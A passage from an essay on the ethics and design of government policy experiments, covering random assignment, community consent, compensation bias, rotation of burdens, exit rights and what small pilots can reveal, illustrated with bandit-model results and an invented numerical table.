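Random assignment gives the cleanest comparison, because districts with better schools or keener parents are equally likely to end up in either group. It can still be unfair when needs differ. MacKay and Cohn doubt that all the families in the American housing experiment had equal claims, because officials probably had data on which were worse off. The philosopher John Broome would give people with weaker claims a smaller chance. MacKay and Cohn reply that people have claims to housing rather than to a chance of it, and that meeting the strongest claims first is not obviously unfair. A ministry could do that and hold a lottery only among districts with similar needs, though the result might then not apply to the neediest.

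Asking for volunteers avoids forcing anyone to take part, but the districts that offer to keep the old programme may be the ones where it works best. An article about informed consent in field experiments, published on the political science site Good Authority, describes a better approach in which researchers first find communities willing to have a new communication platform, involving elected and traditional leaders, and then draw lots among them. The control communities get the platform after data collection ends. This removes the bias within the study, though willing communities may differ from the rest of the country.

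A community can be willing to try a policy when some of its residents are not, and a resident usually cannot opt out of a local tax or school system. Guidance quoted on a World Bank blog allows a representative to agree on a community's behalf when researchers cannot ask everyone. MacKay and Chakrabarti argue in *Government Policy Experiments and Informed Consent* that a government needs no individual consent if it has the right to rule in that area of policy and the data collection respects people's autonomy. Neither approach guarantees that the residents who would lose most from a policy agree to it.

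Payment can make the burden fairer, but it can also change the result. Suppose the districts reserved for the old programme spend their compensation on tutors, which raises scores by 2 points. If the new programme is really 1 point better, the old one will look 1 point better. People may also rate something more favourably if they were paid to try it. *Incentivized Exploration of Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* (2024) assumes that neither the payer nor the participants can separate this bias from the true reward.

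*Incentivized Exploration for Multi-Armed Bandits under Reward Drift* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) shows that biased reports can be manageable. With UCB, Thompson sampling or a rule that explores at random, both regret and total payments grow only logarithmically. But participants in that study are paid only for choosing something other than the apparent best option. A reserved comparison group would be paid every year, which would bias all of its results. Paying all forty districts the same amount would remove most of the bias, but it would cost ten times as much as paying four.

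Rotation spreads the burden across districts. If a different four of forty districts use the old programme each year, every district takes one turn in a decade. If a year on the old programme loses a district 1 point, each district loses 1 point over ten years, whereas under a fixed reserve the same four districts would lose 10 points each. But pupils carry over what they learned under the other programme, which blurs the comparison. And because each district spends only one year at a time on the old programme, rotation cannot reveal a harm that takes fifteen years to appear.

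A right to leave protects people from the worst outcomes, and departures give a warning that does not depend on the allocator's score. People must be able to use the right in practice, since families without savings may be unable to move. If individuals leave, researchers can follow them as in the migration example. If whole districts leave, researchers should keep counting them in their original group, because the districts that stay are likely to be those the old policy suits. This makes the estimated difference too small if many leave, but it prevents the departures from making the old policy look better than it is.

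### Learning from a small pilot

A government could avoid much of this burden if it could learn about one policy while most communities used another. Lizzeri, Shmaya and Yariv (2024), in *Disentangling Exploration from Exploitation*, model a decision-maker who uses one of two projects but can investigate either. A good project pays a steady amount and a bad one pays nothing. They prove that if the decision-maker can devote at least some investigation to the project not in use, they will use the better one in the long run, even if they are impatient. Rothschild's shopkeeper, who learned only about the price in use, could settle permanently on the worse price.

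The table applies their model to an invented case. The current policy reliably brings 10 units a year. A new one would bring 15 if it is good and nothing if it is bad. Investigation takes five years on average to reveal which it is, in either case, and the government discounts the future at 5% a year. The table's values are discounted annual averages.

| Chance that the new policy is good | Never test it | Test it by adopting it everywhere | Investigate it separately |
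|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10 | 9.75 | 11 |
| 40% | 10 | 10.8 | 11.6 |
| 80% | 10 | 13.6 | 13.6 |

A government that can learn whether a policy works only by adopting it everywhere should do so if the chance of success is above 29%. Below that, it should not adopt the policy, so it never learns whether it works. If the government can investigate separately, it can learn at any chance of success, and it should adopt the policy before the answer arrives only if that chance is above 67%. Separate investigation is most valuable at the 29% threshold, where it adds about 1.1 units a year. It adds nothing above 67%, and little when answers arrive almost at once or extremely slowly.

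Lizzeri and colleagues also show that the policy most likely to succeed is not always the one to investigate. Suppose the current policy has an 80% chance of being worth 10 units and is otherwise worth nothing, so its expected value is 8. An alternative has a 30% chance of being worth 15 and is otherwise worth nothing, so its expected value is 4.5. Learning that the alternative is good would bring a gain of 7, so investigating it is worth 0.3 × 7 = 2.1. Learning that the current policy is bad would lead the government to switch to the alternative, for an expected gain of 4.5, so investigating the current policy is worth 0.2 × 4.5 = 0.9. If both investigations take equally long, the government should investigate the alternative. If the alternative could bring only 9 units, the values would be 0.3 and 0.54, and the government should investigate the current policy instead.

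The long-run guarantee requires a decision-maker who stays in office. Successive decision-makers with short terms may all investigate whatever gives quick answers, because none will be in office long enough to benefit from slower ones. In the model, investigation also doesn't worsen outcomes. But most policies can't be investigated unless somebody lives under them, and a pilot reduces this burden but doesn't remove it.

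Small pilots can replace a reserved comparison group when results come quickly, the old policy is easy to restart, and a few communities can show what would happen everywhere. If reading scores fell three years after a national switch to a new reading programme, a ministry that still had the old books could return ten randomly chosen districts to the old programme for two years and compare them with the rest to see whether going back helps.

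It would not show what would have happened if those districts had never switched. It would also be too slow for a harm that takes fifteen years to appear, since the ministry would have to wait another fifteen years for communities that had avoided it. A pilot can also be too small to reveal effects that depend on scale. When a programme coaches only a few job seekers, they take too few jobs from others for the effect to be noticeable, so the French researchers had to vary the share of job seekers coached across whole labour markets. And a country that closes the offices that ran its old pension scheme cannot easily pilot that scheme later, so it would have to keep some communities on it from the start.
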